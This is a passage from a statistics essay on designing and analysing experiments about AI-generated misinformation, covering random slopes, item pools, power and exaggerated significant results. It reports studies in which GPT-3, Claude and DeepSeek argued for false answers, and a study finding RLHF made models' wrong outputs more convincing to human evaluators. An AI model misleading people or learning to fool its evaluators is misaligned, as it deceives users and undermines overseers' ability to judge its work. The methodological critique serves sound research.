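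The estimated effect of deception on one headline is the average change after its deceptive explanation minus the average change after its honest one. The item intercept is in both averages, so it cancels out, leaving $b_1 + I_{1i}$ plus noise. Apart from the noise, averaging over all the headlines gives $b_1$ plus the average of the item slopes $I_{1i}$, which shrinks only as the number of headlines grows.

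For a design like this one, with each participant and each headline split about evenly between honest and deceptive explanations, the squared standard error of the estimated effect is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_{P_1}^2}{N_P} + \frac{\sigma_{I_1}^2}{N_I} + \frac{4\sigma_e^2}{N_R},$$

where the σs are the standard deviations of the participant slopes, item slopes and residuals, and the Ns are the numbers of participants, items and ratings. Neither intercept appears.

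The formula allows a rough estimate of the item slopes in Danry and colleagues' data. The group that saw explanations had 300 people, 11 false headlines and 2,336 ratings of them. The residual standard deviation is about 1.1. For the participant slopes, 0.8 is a guess, but the answer does not depend on it much. To match the published standard error of 0.14, the item slopes need a standard deviation of about 0.4 points:

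$$\frac{0.8^2}{300} + \frac{0.4^2}{11} + \frac{4 \times 1.1^2}{2336} \approx 0.002 + 0.015 + 0.002 = 0.019 \approx 0.14^2.$$

Over three quarters of the uncertainty comes from the middle term. With ten times as many participants, the standard error would fall only from 0.14 to 0.12. Doubling the false headlines to 22, with the same participants giving the same number of ratings, would lower it to 0.11.

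This estimate also supports the main result. If the effect on false headlines has a mean of 1.03 points and a standard deviation of 0.4 across headlines, about 95% of comparable headlines have effects between 0.2 and 1.8. GPT-3's deceptive explanations therefore probably raised belief in nearly every false headline of this sort.

Explanations seem to make the effect of deception more variable. The standard error is 0.14 with explanations and 0.10 with verdicts alone, although the two groups were almost the same size. This is probably because a bare verdict reads the same for every headline, while some explanations are more convincing than others. With 11 headlines, the evidence is only suggestive.

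### Seventeen true headlines and eleven false ones

Headline intercepts don't cancel out when true headlines are compared with false ones, because each headline is either true or false and is therefore nested within truth. They do cancel out when honest explanations are compared with deceptive ones, since every headline can have both. If the true headlines happen to be unusually plausible, that plausibility becomes part of the difference between true and false.

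The preprint's list of items contains 17 true headlines and 11 false ones. However many people rate them, the standard error of a comparison between the two sets cannot fall below

$$\sigma_{I_0} \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{17} + \frac{1}{11}} \approx 0.39\,\sigma_{I_0},$$

where $\sigma_{I_0}$ is the standard deviation of the headlines' intercepts. An even split of 14 a side would give 0.38, so the imbalance hardly matters. What matters is that there are 28 headlines and not 11,780.

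In the last row of the table of standard errors, the true headlines' average rating is 2.16 points higher than the false headlines', with a standard error of 0.13. Nearly all of that error comes from differences between headlines, so it would still be about 0.12 with unlimited participants.

A gap of 2.16 points is large enough to be safe anyway, but smaller differences are not. Deceptive explanations moved belief in true headlines by 1.41 points and belief in false ones by 1.03. The difference of 0.38 has a standard error of about 0.18, so it only just reaches significance. Even if it is real, it may not show that AI systems are better at undermining truths than at promoting falsehoods, because the particular headlines used could explain it. It may be easier to talk someone out of a dull report about a redistricting case than to talk them into believing that Vladimir Putin bombed a villa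 belonging to Biden.

The finding that invalid logic weakened deceptive explanations of false headlines (p = 0.02) rests on even fewer items. Danry and colleagues cite it when they recommend teaching people to spot such flaws. Their advice may be sound, but the finding is thin evidence for it. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, and according to the list of items, 4 of the 11 false headlines had a valid one and 7 had an invalid one. If we judge significance by the number of headlines, the p-value is between 0.03 and 0.05. The 4 valid explanations may also have differed from the 7 invalid ones in other ways, such as how specific they were.

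### What happens without random slopes

Many researchers who use mixed models include random intercepts but leave out random slopes. Such a model has "random effects for participants and items", but it assumes that deception works equally well on every person and item.

Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 participants and either 12 or 24 items, generating 100,000 datasets for each set-up. The treatment had no average effect, but its effect varied across people and items. When every item appeared in both conditions, the intercepts-only model produced false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. The model with all the slopes produced them 5.6% to 7.2% of the time, depending on the number of items and the method of calculating p-values. The intercepts-only model also did worse than the old by-participant test, which ignores items altogether and had a false positive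 rate of 14 to 18%.

More items made the intercepts-only model worse because additional ratings reduce the residual noise, which is the only noise this model includes in the effect's standard error. The additional ratings don't reduce the differences in how strongly the 24 participants respond.

The intercepts-only model, which leaves out the slopes, detected real effects more often than the full model, but once Barr and colleagues corrected for its false positives, it had slightly less power.

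The mistake was common at the time. Among 20 articles in the *Journal of Memory and Language* that used mixed models, Barr and colleagues found six that included only random intercepts, three that included the full set of random effects, and six that did not specify their random effects.

A year earlier, Judd, Westfall and Kenny had given social psychologists a similar warning in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). Their example was tests of implicit attitudes, which use photographs of particular Black and white people to represent whole groups. Under realistic conditions, an analysis that ignores differences between such photographs can have a false positive rate above 50%.

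### One line of R

In the statistical language R, the package lme4 fits the full model with one line:

```
lmer(change ~ deceptive + (1 + deceptive | participant) + (1 + deceptive | headline), data = d)
```

The part before the first bracket asks for the average effect of deception. Each bracket asks for an intercept (the 1) and a slope (the word "deceptive") that vary across the units named after the bar. Here is a shortened version of the output for an invented dataset with 300 participants, 28 headlines and 6,000 ratings on a 0–100 scale. (The degrees of freedom come from an add-on package, lmerTest.)

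```
Random effects:
 Groups       Name          Std.Dev.
 participant  (Intercept)      8.0
              deceptive       12.0
 headline     (Intercept)      6.0
              deceptive       10.0
 Residual                     22.0

Fixed effects:
              Estimate   Std. Error   df   t value
 (Intercept)     -6.0          1.3    45      -4.7
 deceptive       14.0          2.1    40       6.7
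```

The last line shows that deception moves people 14 points further from the truth, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 18. The estimate has only about 40 degrees of freedom, despite the 6,000 ratings, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 28 headlines.

The slope for headlines has a standard deviation of 10, so the effect on a single new headline could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 34 points. On about one headline in twelve, the deceptive explanation would move people no further from the truth than the honest one does, or would even backfire. Clustered standard errors would give a similar interval for the average effect but would not show how much the effect varies across headlines.

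Replacing both brackets with `(1 | participant) + (1 | headline)` removes the slopes. The estimate stays at 14, but its standard error drops from 2.1 to about 0.6, and the interval narrows to between 13 and 15. If the average effect were zero and everything else stayed the same, a researcher using this version would report a significant effect more than half the time.

### When the full model is too much

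Barr and colleagues recommend including every random effect that the design allows ("keep it maximal"). Other statisticians have since argued for keeping only the random effects that the data support. Their argument is strongest for complicated designs. An experiment that crosses two levels of detail with three levels of confidence has six conditions, so a full model needs 6 standard deviations and 15 correlations for participants, and the same for items. Few datasets can be used to estimate all 42 numbers precisely, and estimating terms that are really zero reduces power.

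Barr and colleagues tested power in the case least favourable to the full model, in which the slopes did not vary. The full model lost only a little power compared with the intercepts-only model, at least in a simple two-condition experiment. The loss was greatest when there were few items and each appeared in both conditions.

The full model may also fail to converge, meaning that the software searches for the values that best fit the data but finds no stable answer. It may also produce a "singular" fit, usually because the software has estimated some standard deviation as exactly zero. In the simulations with 12 items, each appearing in both conditions, more than 99% of full models converged. Real data are less tidy, and models of yes-or-no answers fail more often.

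A researcher whose model fails to converge should try other simplifications before removing the slopes. Barr and colleagues found that removing the correlations between intercepts and slopes did almost no harm, and neither did removing the intercepts of units that appear in both conditions. Dropping the item slope because it is not statistically significant is riskier, since with few items the test has little power and can easily miss substantial variation in the slope. Procedures that began without slopes and added them one at a time in an arbitrary order had high false positive rates, especially with 12 items.

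A model that converges may still estimate the variation between items poorly. With 28 items, the true standard deviation of the slopes could plausibly be between 0.8 and 1.4 times the estimate. With six, it could be from 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate, even if each item's effect is known exactly. With so few items, it may be better to skip the model and run the old by-item test on the six effects. That test ignores differences between participants in how strongly they respond, but those differences matter little with several hundred participants. In the invented dataset above, they account for about a tenth of the squared standard error.

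### A study with intercepts only

Some studies still use the intercepts-only model. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, a 2025 study of how detail and confident wording affect belief, included random intercepts for participants and claims but no random slopes. Its 304 participants each judged 24 claims, and every claim had versions with low and high detail and three levels of confidence. By Barr and colleagues' standard, the model should have let the effects of detail and confidence vary across both participants and claims.

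The omission probably did not change the main conclusions, because the study used 240 claims. High detail moved beliefs an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI system's position than low detail, and a neutral tone moved them an estimated 5.8 points further than a hesitant one, each with a standard error of 1.16. If each effect varied with a standard deviation of 10 points across claims and 10 points across people, the standard errors with 240 claims and 304 people would rise to about 1.4 or 1.5, and both effects would remain significant. With 12 claims, the standard errors would be above 3, and the effect of detail would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

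## A quiz with AI persuaders: what more questions per participant add

Researchers can easily ask a few more questions once someone has agreed to take part in an experiment, so most collect many ratings per person, such as 20 in the headline experiment and 24 in the study of confident wording. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* reports a quiz experiment that helps show how much extra questions add, because the researchers tracked how people's responses changed from one question to the next.

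The main study, run in February 2025, used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) finds that newer systems beat even skilled human persuaders, based on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. That is an average of fewer than three conversations per person, compared with ten in the quiz.

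### Ten questions out of 54

The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans and made each one a quiz taker or a persuader. Of the quiz takers, 180 worked alone, about 350 chatted with a human persuader before each answer, and about 350 chatted with Claude. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a bonus.

Each question had two possible answers. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer, so nearly every quiz taker met both honest and deceptive arguments. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a human or an AI and that the advice might not be helpful.

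The questions came from three sets of 18:

- Trivia questions were true-or-false statements, such as "Venison is the name of ox meat."
- Illusion questions paired the right answer with an invented one. One asked whether the longest river in South America is the Amazon or the "Oiticica".
- Forecasting questions were about events two weeks away, such as whether New York would be warmer than today. Nobody knew the answers yet, so the persuaders received the recent trend instead, and arguing against the trend counted as deception.

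Each quiz contained three questions from each set and a tenth question from the whole pool. Each person answered only ten questions, but the study covered 54, whereas giving everyone the same quiz would have covered only ten. A researcher can therefore choose the size of the pool separately from the length of the quiz.

The drawback is that there is little data on any single question. Each question went to about 65 people in the Claude condition, and only about 33 of them heard a deceptive argument. The difference between Claude and human persuaders on one question has a standard error of about 12 percentage points, which is too large to tell which questions Claude did especially well on.

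### Compliance and accuracy

The researchers measured compliance (the share of questions on which people chose the answer their persuader argued for) and accuracy (the share they got right).

| | Alone | Human persuader | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with deception | – | 35.4% | 45.7% |
| Compliance with honest persuasion | – | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy under deception | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |
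| Accuracy under honest persuasion | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |

Compliance exaggerates the effect of deception, because people who worked alone chose the wrong answer about 30% of the time. The drop in accuracy from the solo quiz is a better measure. It was 7.8 points with human deceivers and 15.1 points with Claude.

### What a test on averages leaves out

To test whether Claude deceived people more often than humans did, the researchers first calculated each quiz taker's own compliance rate over the deceptive questions. That gave one percentage per person, about 350 in each condition. They then used a t-test, which compares the difference between two group averages with the spread of individual scores. The scores had standard deviations of 31.7 and 27.8 points, so the 10.3-point difference has a standard error of

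$$\sqrt{\frac{31.7^2}{354} + \frac{27.8^2}{353}} \approx 2.2.$$

The difference is more than four times its standard error, which makes it highly significant.

This is a by-participant test, so it treats the 54 questions as fixed. The calculation above would be the same if the pool held 12 questions or 5,000.

The test captures some of the variation between questions, because some people got harder quizzes than others and this adds to the spread between people. But Claude's advantage over human persuaders may also be larger on some questions than on others, and the test doesn't properly account for that.

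If Claude's advantage varied across questions with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would rise from 2.2 to about 3.0, and the result would still be significant. It would stop being significant only if the standard deviation reached about 34 points. Humans would then beat Claude by more than 20 points on about one question in six, which is hard to believe. So the finding that Claude was the better deceiver probably extends to other questions like these.

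The researchers also fitted mixed models. The one they planned in advance let accuracy vary between participants but not between questions. A later one, which a reviewer suggested, added random intercepts for questions. None of the models they report lets Claude's advantage differ from question to question, although they used the later one to test whether the advantage depended on a question's difficulty and found no sign that it did.

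### The same persuaders on different questions

The choice of questions had a much larger effect on the compliance rates themselves. When the researchers left out the forecasting questions, the figures changed as follows:

| Compliance with deception | All three sets | Trivia and illusion only |
|---|---|---|
| Human persuader | 35.4% | 28.2% |
| Claude | 45.7% | 40.0% |
| Difference | 10.3 points | 11.8 points |

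Compliance with human deceivers fell by about 7 points, although the persuaders and quiz takers were the same. That drop is more than two thirds the size of the gap between Claude and the humans. The gap hardly changed, because compliance with Claude fell by a similar amount.

The forecasting questions raised compliance mainly because people were guessing. These questions made up a third of the quiz, so compliance on them must have been about 50% for the human average to be 35.4%. Solo quiz takers seem to have got only 50 to 55% of them right. When people cannot know which of two answers is right, about half will agree with a persuader who has no influence on them.

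Easy questions distort the results in a different way. More than 90% of solo quiz takers answered 12 of the 54 questions correctly. Without these questions, Claude's deception reduced accuracy by 10.9 points instead of 15.1. Given these two averages, accuracy on the 12 easy questions must have fallen by between 20 and 30 points. This makes sense because a persuader can do more damage where nearly everyone starts out right. A researcher could therefore make the same model look more or less harmful by changing the share of easy questions.

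Leaving out the 12 easy questions also reduced Claude's advantage over humans at *honest* persuasion, from 3.5 points (p = 0.010) to 2.7 points (p = 0.113). The advantage was small to begin with, and its statistical significance depended on which questions were in the pool. But a drop of less than a point is no evidence that the advantage exists only on easy questions.

### A second model with a new set of questions

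The researchers then ran a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company. They replaced the forecasting questions with 12 about conspiracy theories and 6 about personal finance, which they considered closer to everyday life. They recruited 374 people to take the quiz with DeepSeek and 185 to take it alone. They did not recruit human persuaders, so they had to compare DeepSeek with those from the main study.

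The researchers compared DeepSeek with human persuaders using only the trivia and illusion questions, because the full quizzes differed in their questions as well as their persuaders. People complied with DeepSeek's deception 34.7% of the time, compared with 28.2% for human deceivers (p = 0.013). The difference for honest persuasion was not significant.

They were less careful when comparing the two models. The paper's discussion describes DeepSeek as similar or even more effective at deception, but if either model was more effective, it was probably Claude. DeepSeek's deception lowered accuracy by 17.5 points in the follow-up and Claude's lowered it by 15.1 in the main study, using different quizzes. On the trivia and illusion questions, which both studies used, people complied with DeepSeek's deception less often than with Claude's (34.7% against 40.0%, p = 0.058), and Claude's deception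 lowered accuracy by about 19 points.

Even this comparison has a weakness, because the two groups signed up for different studies rather than being randomly assigned to Claude or DeepSeek. Two models with one set of instructions are also a small sample of AI persuaders, however many questions the quiz contains. The sample of human persuaders is larger, at around 350 people.

### Why a longer quiz can tell you less

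Asking each person more questions makes that person's average more precise, but the gain soon tapers off. A rough estimate from the published standard deviations suggests that the standard error for the comparison of deceivers would be about 3.7 points with one deceptive question per person, 2.2 with five, and 1.9 with ten. Even with unlimited questions it would be 1.6, because some people are more easily swayed than others, and only adding participants reduces the error from that variation.

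Participants' compliance with AI persuaders also declines as the quiz goes on. Across honest and deceptive questions combined, compliance with Claude began about 13 points above compliance with human persuaders and then fell by about 1 point per question, while the human rate stayed flat. Compliance with DeepSeek began about 7 points above the human rate and fell by 0.8 points per question.

Nearly all of the decline came from deception. Compliance with Claude's false arguments fell by 1.6 points per question, while compliance with its honest arguments did not fall significantly. If the decline was steady, Claude's average advantage of 10.3 points as a deceiver was about 17 points on the first question and 3 on the tenth. The average describes people about halfway through a ten-question quiz, and would have been different for a shorter or longer quiz.

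Part of the reason seems to be that people noticed Claude was misleading them. Some participants stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before such an experience to 60.5% after it. For DeepSeek, it fell from 67.0% to 57.4%.

These comparisons are correlational, because participants were not randomly assigned to see through a false argument. People who know a lot are more likely to see through one, and they may be harder to persuade anyway. But the same should be true of people paired with human deceivers, whose compliance hardly changed (60.0% and 59.1%), so distrust of the models is the more likely explanation.

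It is less clear why people's compliance with human deceivers did not decline significantly. Believing that the persuader was an AI does not seem to explain the difference between human and AI persuaders. About half of the people paired with a human wrongly thought they were talking to an AI, and their compliance did not decline significantly either. The researchers suspect the models' confident, repetitive style, though they warn that this comparison had little statistical power.

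We can use the decline to roughly estimate what different quiz lengths would have achieved with the same number of people. The table's estimate for the 20-question quiz assumes that Claude's advantage stops shrinking after the tenth question.

| Questions per person | Average advantage in deception | Standard error | Advantage ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 points | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 points | 2.2 | 4.6 |
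| 20 | 7 points | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The last column shows how clearly the study would separate Claude from human deceivers. Ten questions are no better than five, and 20 are worse, because the effect shrinks faster than the standard error. The figures are rough, but they show that extra questions can reduce power when participants learn from them.

If everyone had answered the questions in the same order, the last ones would have seemed resistant to deception simply because people had become suspicious by then. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes this problem in brain-scanning studies, where a fixed order mixes the effects of order with those of the material. The random order spreads the suspicion evenly over the questions but does not remove it.

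A researcher who wants to know how people respond to their first misleading answer could analyse only the first question. About 177 people in each condition heard a deceptive argument on that question, so the standard error would be about 5 points, which is small enough to detect an advantage of 17 points but not one of 5. The researcher could instead include the question's position in the model and report the estimated effect for the first question.

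Which part of the quiz is most realistic depends on how often the assistant is right. Claude argued for the wrong answer about half the time, so people had good reason to become suspicious. A commercial chatbot is right far more often, so its users may stay as trusting as people were on the first question. This fits the earlier result that an assistant with a helpful record misled people about twice as much as one with a mixed record.

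### Planning the study by simulation

The researchers chose the size of their main study by simulation. Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021) describe this method in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*. It involves simulating many datasets in which the effect exists, analysing each one, and calculating power as the share of results that are significant.

For the quiz, the procedure went like this:

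1. The researchers ran a pilot with 35 people, who answered five questions each. They used it to estimate how often people would get each question right.
2. They assumed that an AI persuader would raise compliance by 10% and a human one by 5%.
3. They simulated the experiment with these values 1,000 times.
4. They ran their planned test on each simulated dataset and counted how often it detected the difference between AI and human persuaders.
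5. They varied the number of questions per person and settled on ten. The analysis called for 1,050 participants, 750 of them quiz takers, to reach 90% power.

The assumed difference of 5 points was about 0.27 standard deviations of participants' average compliance. An experiment with two groups of 300 would detect it about 91% of the time.

The pilot could provide very little information about individual questions. Thirty-five people answering five questions each give 175 answers, or about three per question in a pool of 54. The researchers acknowledged that the estimates for single questions would be unreliable and hoped that the average would be good enough. It probably was for average difficulty, but three answers per question are too few to show how much Claude's advantage varies between questions. The researchers don't mention this variation when they describe the simulation. They also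 don't mention any decline over the quiz, which may be why ten questions looked like a good use of money.

To include variation between questions, the simulation needs three changes. First, each run should draw 54 new questions, each with its own difficulty and its own advantage for the AI persuader. If all 1,000 runs used the same 54 questions, the simulation would estimate the power to detect an effect on those questions only. Second, simulated compliance should fall as the quiz goes on. Third, the analysis of each run should use a mixed model with a random slope for questions.

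The table shows approximately how the first of these changes would affect the planned study, assuming 300 people per group and a true advantage of 5 points. The columns compare the full pool with a pool of 18 questions, the size of one set.

| Standard deviation of the advantage across questions | Power with 54 questions | Power with 18 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 91% | 91% |
| 5 points | 85% | 74% |
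| 10 points | 69% | 41% |
| 15 points | 50% | 24% |

A test on participants' averages assumes that the size of the pool makes no difference, as in the top row. With a standard deviation of 10 points, a study designed for 90% power has less than 70%. The observed difference in overall compliance was 7.6 points rather than 5, so the study had some spare power.

It is hard to know which row applies. Kumle and colleagues stress that a simulation is only as accurate as the values that go into it, and they recommend taking them from an earlier, independent study with plenty of data. *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study of language production* (2024) followed this approach for picture-naming experiments, estimating from real data how much the effect varied between people and between items, then simulating studies with 12 to 96 participants and 20, 40 or 90 items.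 *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* shows how to do this with ready-made software that draws different numbers of participants and items from an existing dataset.

The quiz researchers had no such dataset when they planned their study, but they have since published their own. It contains thousands of answers to the 54 questions, enough for a rough estimate of how much Claude's advantage varied from question to question. Anyone planning a similar experiment could start from that estimate and repeat the simulation with values well above and below it.

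## Twenty-five participants per condition: what small studies can detect

The quiz had about 350 people in each condition with a persuader. Many experiments on misleading AI outputs have far fewer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared five ways of presenting an AI system's solution to an exam problem, with 25 people in each condition.

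### Eight exam problems, half with wrong answers

The problems came from JEE-Bench, a collection of maths, physics and chemistry questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering institutes. The participants were high-school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem themselves. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and decided whether each answer was correct. They earned $3, plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

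One group saw only the answers. The others also saw R1's reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer), a summary of that trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
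| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

False trust is the share of approved answers that are wrong. People who saw reasoning traces approved 75 right answers and 54 wrong ones, so their false trust was 54/129, or 41.9%. This measure depends heavily on how often the AI system is wrong. If only one answer in ten were wrong and people approved answers at the same rates, false trust would be about 7%. The share of wrong answers approved is a better guide to how misleading an explanation is.

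In Palod and colleagues' results, false trust was highest without an explanation. This doesn't support the claim in their introduction that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation. Traces left approval of wrong answers almost unchanged and raised approval of right ones.

The condition with arguments for and against had the lowest false trust rate and the fewest wrong answers approved, but the highest and lowest false trust rates differ by only 6.4 percentage points, about one standard error.

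### What 25 people per group can detect

Suppose 25 people rate a false claim after reading a misleading answer, and another 25 rate it after reading an accurate one. Each person gives one rating, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of

$$25 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{25} + \frac{1}{25}} \approx 7.1.$$

With groups this small, a difference has to be about 14 points, or two standard errors, to be significant. A true effect of exactly 14 points would miss that threshold half the time, so 80% power requires a true effect of about 20 points.

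If the misleading answer really shifts belief by 3 points, the experiment will find a significant difference about 7% of the time. It would do so 5% of the time if the answer had no effect at all. To raise the power to 80%, the researcher needs

$$2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{25}{3}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}090$$

people per group. (The 1.96 is the threshold for significance in a large sample, and the 0.84 is the extra margin for 80% power.) This calculation leaves out differences between items, which can cap power however many people take part.

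The experiment with exam problems was about as precise as this example. Each person judged four wrong answers, so each condition had about 100 such judgements. If one person's judgements are unrelated to each other, the difference between two conditions again has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The study could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. The largest difference in approval of wrong answers was 11 points, between people given an argument for the answer and people given arguments for and against it.

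Palod and colleagues nevertheless report that this difference was significant (p = 0.017), using a mixed model with random intercepts for participants and problems. The result is doubtful. A simple comparison of the two percentages, treating every judgement as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.12. The published interval also implies a standard error about a fifth smaller than that of the simple comparison, although allowing for participants and problems in this type of model should make it larger. The paper's own interval for the standardised difference includes zero.

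The finding that arguments for and against made people more accurate than no explanation (p = 0.032) has the same problem. The simple interval for that 7.3-point difference runs from −2.6 to 17.0.

The sample of problems was also less varied than it looks. Four of the eight problems were the same for everyone, two with right answers and two with wrong ones, so half of all judgements of wrong answers concern the same two problems. The researchers drew the other four at random for each participant, which adds variety, but the statistical model has no random slope for problems.

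The study does support the broader conclusion that people who could not solve the problems were poor at spotting wrong answers, and that none of the explanations made them good at it. Even in the most accurate conditions, they judged only about 60% of answers correctly, when guessing would give 50%. The upper end of the 95% interval is 67%.

### Significant results that exaggerate

Low power raises the risk of missing real effects, and it also distorts the effects that researchers do find. In the example with 25 people per group, an estimate has to reach 14 points to be significant, so every significant estimate is over four times the size of the true 3-point shift. Significant estimates average about 17 points in size, nearly six times the true shift.

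Some significant results are also in the wrong direction. Chance can produce a difference of −14 points as well as +14, and when the true effect is small compared with the standard error, the negative difference isn't much rarer. In about one significant result in eight, the misleading answer would appear to have moved people *towards* the truth.

The statisticians Gelman and Carlin call these errors Type M (for magnitude) and Type S (for sign). Both shrink as the sample grows:

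| People per group | Smallest significant estimate | Power for a 3-point shift | Average size of significant estimates | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14.2 points | 7% | 17 points | 12% |
| 100 | 7.0 points | 13% | 9 points | 2% |
| 400 | 3.5 points | 40% | 5 points | under 0.1% |
| 1,090 | 2.1 points | 80% | 3.4 points | almost none |

Published effects can be exaggerated even when no researcher does anything wrong. If 100 teams each ran the experiment with 25 people per group and journals published only the significant results, readers would find about seven papers, most reporting that misleading answers shift belief by 14 points or more. The average shift across all 100 studies would be about 3 points.

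Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, use a hypothetical comparison of two chatbots to illustrate the problem with small samples. If 65% of all people prefer chatbot B, a sample of 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 detects it only about 30% of the time. In the samples of 25 that give a significant result, an average of about 76% of people prefer B, so its lead over an even split appears to be about 26 points instead of 15.

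A significant result therefore doesn't prove that the study had enough power. Recalculating power from the observed effect doesn't settle the question either, and Card and colleagues advise against it. In the example, a researcher who got a significant 17-point difference and treated it as the true effect would calculate a power of about 65%, when the actual power was 7%.

### Large effects: tests with 21 and 24 people

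A small study can detect an effect if the effect is large. In the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 123 undergraduates each discussed five reasoning questions with GPT-4.5. The assistant established a good, mixed or bad record over the first four conversations, and the main tests used only the fifth. In that conversation, the assistant argued for a false answer with 24 of the participants who had seen a good record and 21 of those who had seen a mixed one.

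In the mixed models, confidence shifted towards the false answer by an estimated 46 points with the helpful assistant and 23 points with the mixed assistant. The standard errors were about 8 and 10 points, so the 95% intervals run from about 28 to 65 and from 2 to 44. The first result is secure even with 24 people, but the second shows little more than that the effect is above zero.

For the last conversation, the researchers chose a question on which the participant had little confidence (21% on average), which made large effects more likely. This is a sensible way to get more out of a small sample, but someone who had been guessing and simply guessed again would, on average, move about 10 points towards the assistant's answer without being persuaded. A separate test of how often people switched answers allowed for this and was significant for both assistants.

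In a later experiment with 420 people, the last question was instead the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. When people learned the right answer after each conversation, the helpful assistant still talked 67% of them into a false answer, compared with 21% for the consistently wrong one. In the first experiment, which also included true answers, the figures were 95% and 61%. A good record made the assistant more persuasive in both experiments, but the success rates depended heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

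The smaller differences in the first experiment are much less certain. The mixed assistant shifted confidence 11 points further than the consistently wrong one, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.17). The researchers also found no sign that true answers were more persuasive than false ones. False answers were an estimated 8 points more persuasive, but the interval runs from 20 points in favour of false answers to 5 points in favour of true ones, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage for true answers.

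An advantage for true answers did appear in the first conversation, before the assistant had a record. In the first experiment alone, the assistant persuaded 81% of people when arguing for a true answer and 61% when arguing for a false one, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.083). Pooling this experiment with a second one of 128 people gave 84% and 57% (p = 0.002). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirmation, but it shows how pooling comparable small studies can help detect a difference.

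### Repeated measures and a baseline rating

Much of the noise in a small study comes from differences between people. A researcher can remove a lot of it by testing each person under both conditions.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people approve of, also makes its wrong outputs more convincing. The language models it tested are now long outdated. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge answers to reading-comprehension questions and 10 students to judge computer programs, and randomly sampled 250 questions for each task. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which, and never saw the same question twice.

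Participants approved a larger share of the models' wrong outputs after the models were trained. For reading comprehension, the share rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one version of the training and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The models hardly got better at the tasks.

Wen and colleagues compared each person's overall error rate before and after the training to check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced this result. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading comparisons (p = 0.003 in both) and for nine of the ten programmers (p = 0.049). Ten people is a very small sample, but if the training made no difference, nine or more of them would change in the same direction only about 2% of the time.

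This study used few people and many items, the reverse of the propaganda experiment. Its results probably extend to other questions of the same kind, but they come from only three training runs on small models. They show that RLHF *can* make a model more misleading, but not how often it does.

Adjusting for the first rating in a standard belief experiment also reduces noise. If the first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, the adjustment cuts the unexplained standard deviation from 25 points to 15. The number of people needed to detect a 3-point shift then falls from 1,090 per group to about 390.

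Combining both methods helps even more. Suppose the same 50 people each rate ten claims before and after an answer, with five misleading answers and five accurate ones. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 8 points, and there are enough items for their differences to average out, the smallest effect the study can detect with 80% power falls from 20 points to about 5. The study could then reliably detect many real effects, but not a 3-point shift.

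Dividing a small sample into subgroups makes the estimates even less precise. Palod and colleagues split their results by whether people said they knew how to solve a problem, might solve it with more time, or could not solve it, and then discuss which explanation works best at each level of familiarity. Each condition had only about 200 judgements before the split, so these comparisons are useful mainly as ideas to test in a larger study.

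### Three raters and a hundred texts

Small samples have long been normal in language technology research, where people often rate the quality of a model's output. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons between models from 41 papers at a major 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 texts or fewer, and the most common design used three raters.

Simulations based on the variation between raters and texts in several large datasets provide an estimate of the power of a design with three raters and 100 texts. With the variation in most of the datasets, this design was too small to detect differences between models of less than 20 points on a 100-point scale. Even when ratings varied less, detecting a 5-point difference with 100 texts took ten or more ratings per text.

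Practice seems to have changed little. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts written by language models. The papers that gave the numbers had a median of three raters and 170 rated samples. Only 9% of the papers reported statistical measures such as confidence intervals or significance tests, and none used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

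Most of these studies measured the quality of a text, not its effect on anyone's beliefs. Three trained raters may be enough to catch factual errors that any expert would recognise, but they are far too few to measure how the public responds to a misleading answer, because the differences between people are part of what the researcher is studying.

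## Twenty vignettes about secrets: the case for fewer, better-chosen items

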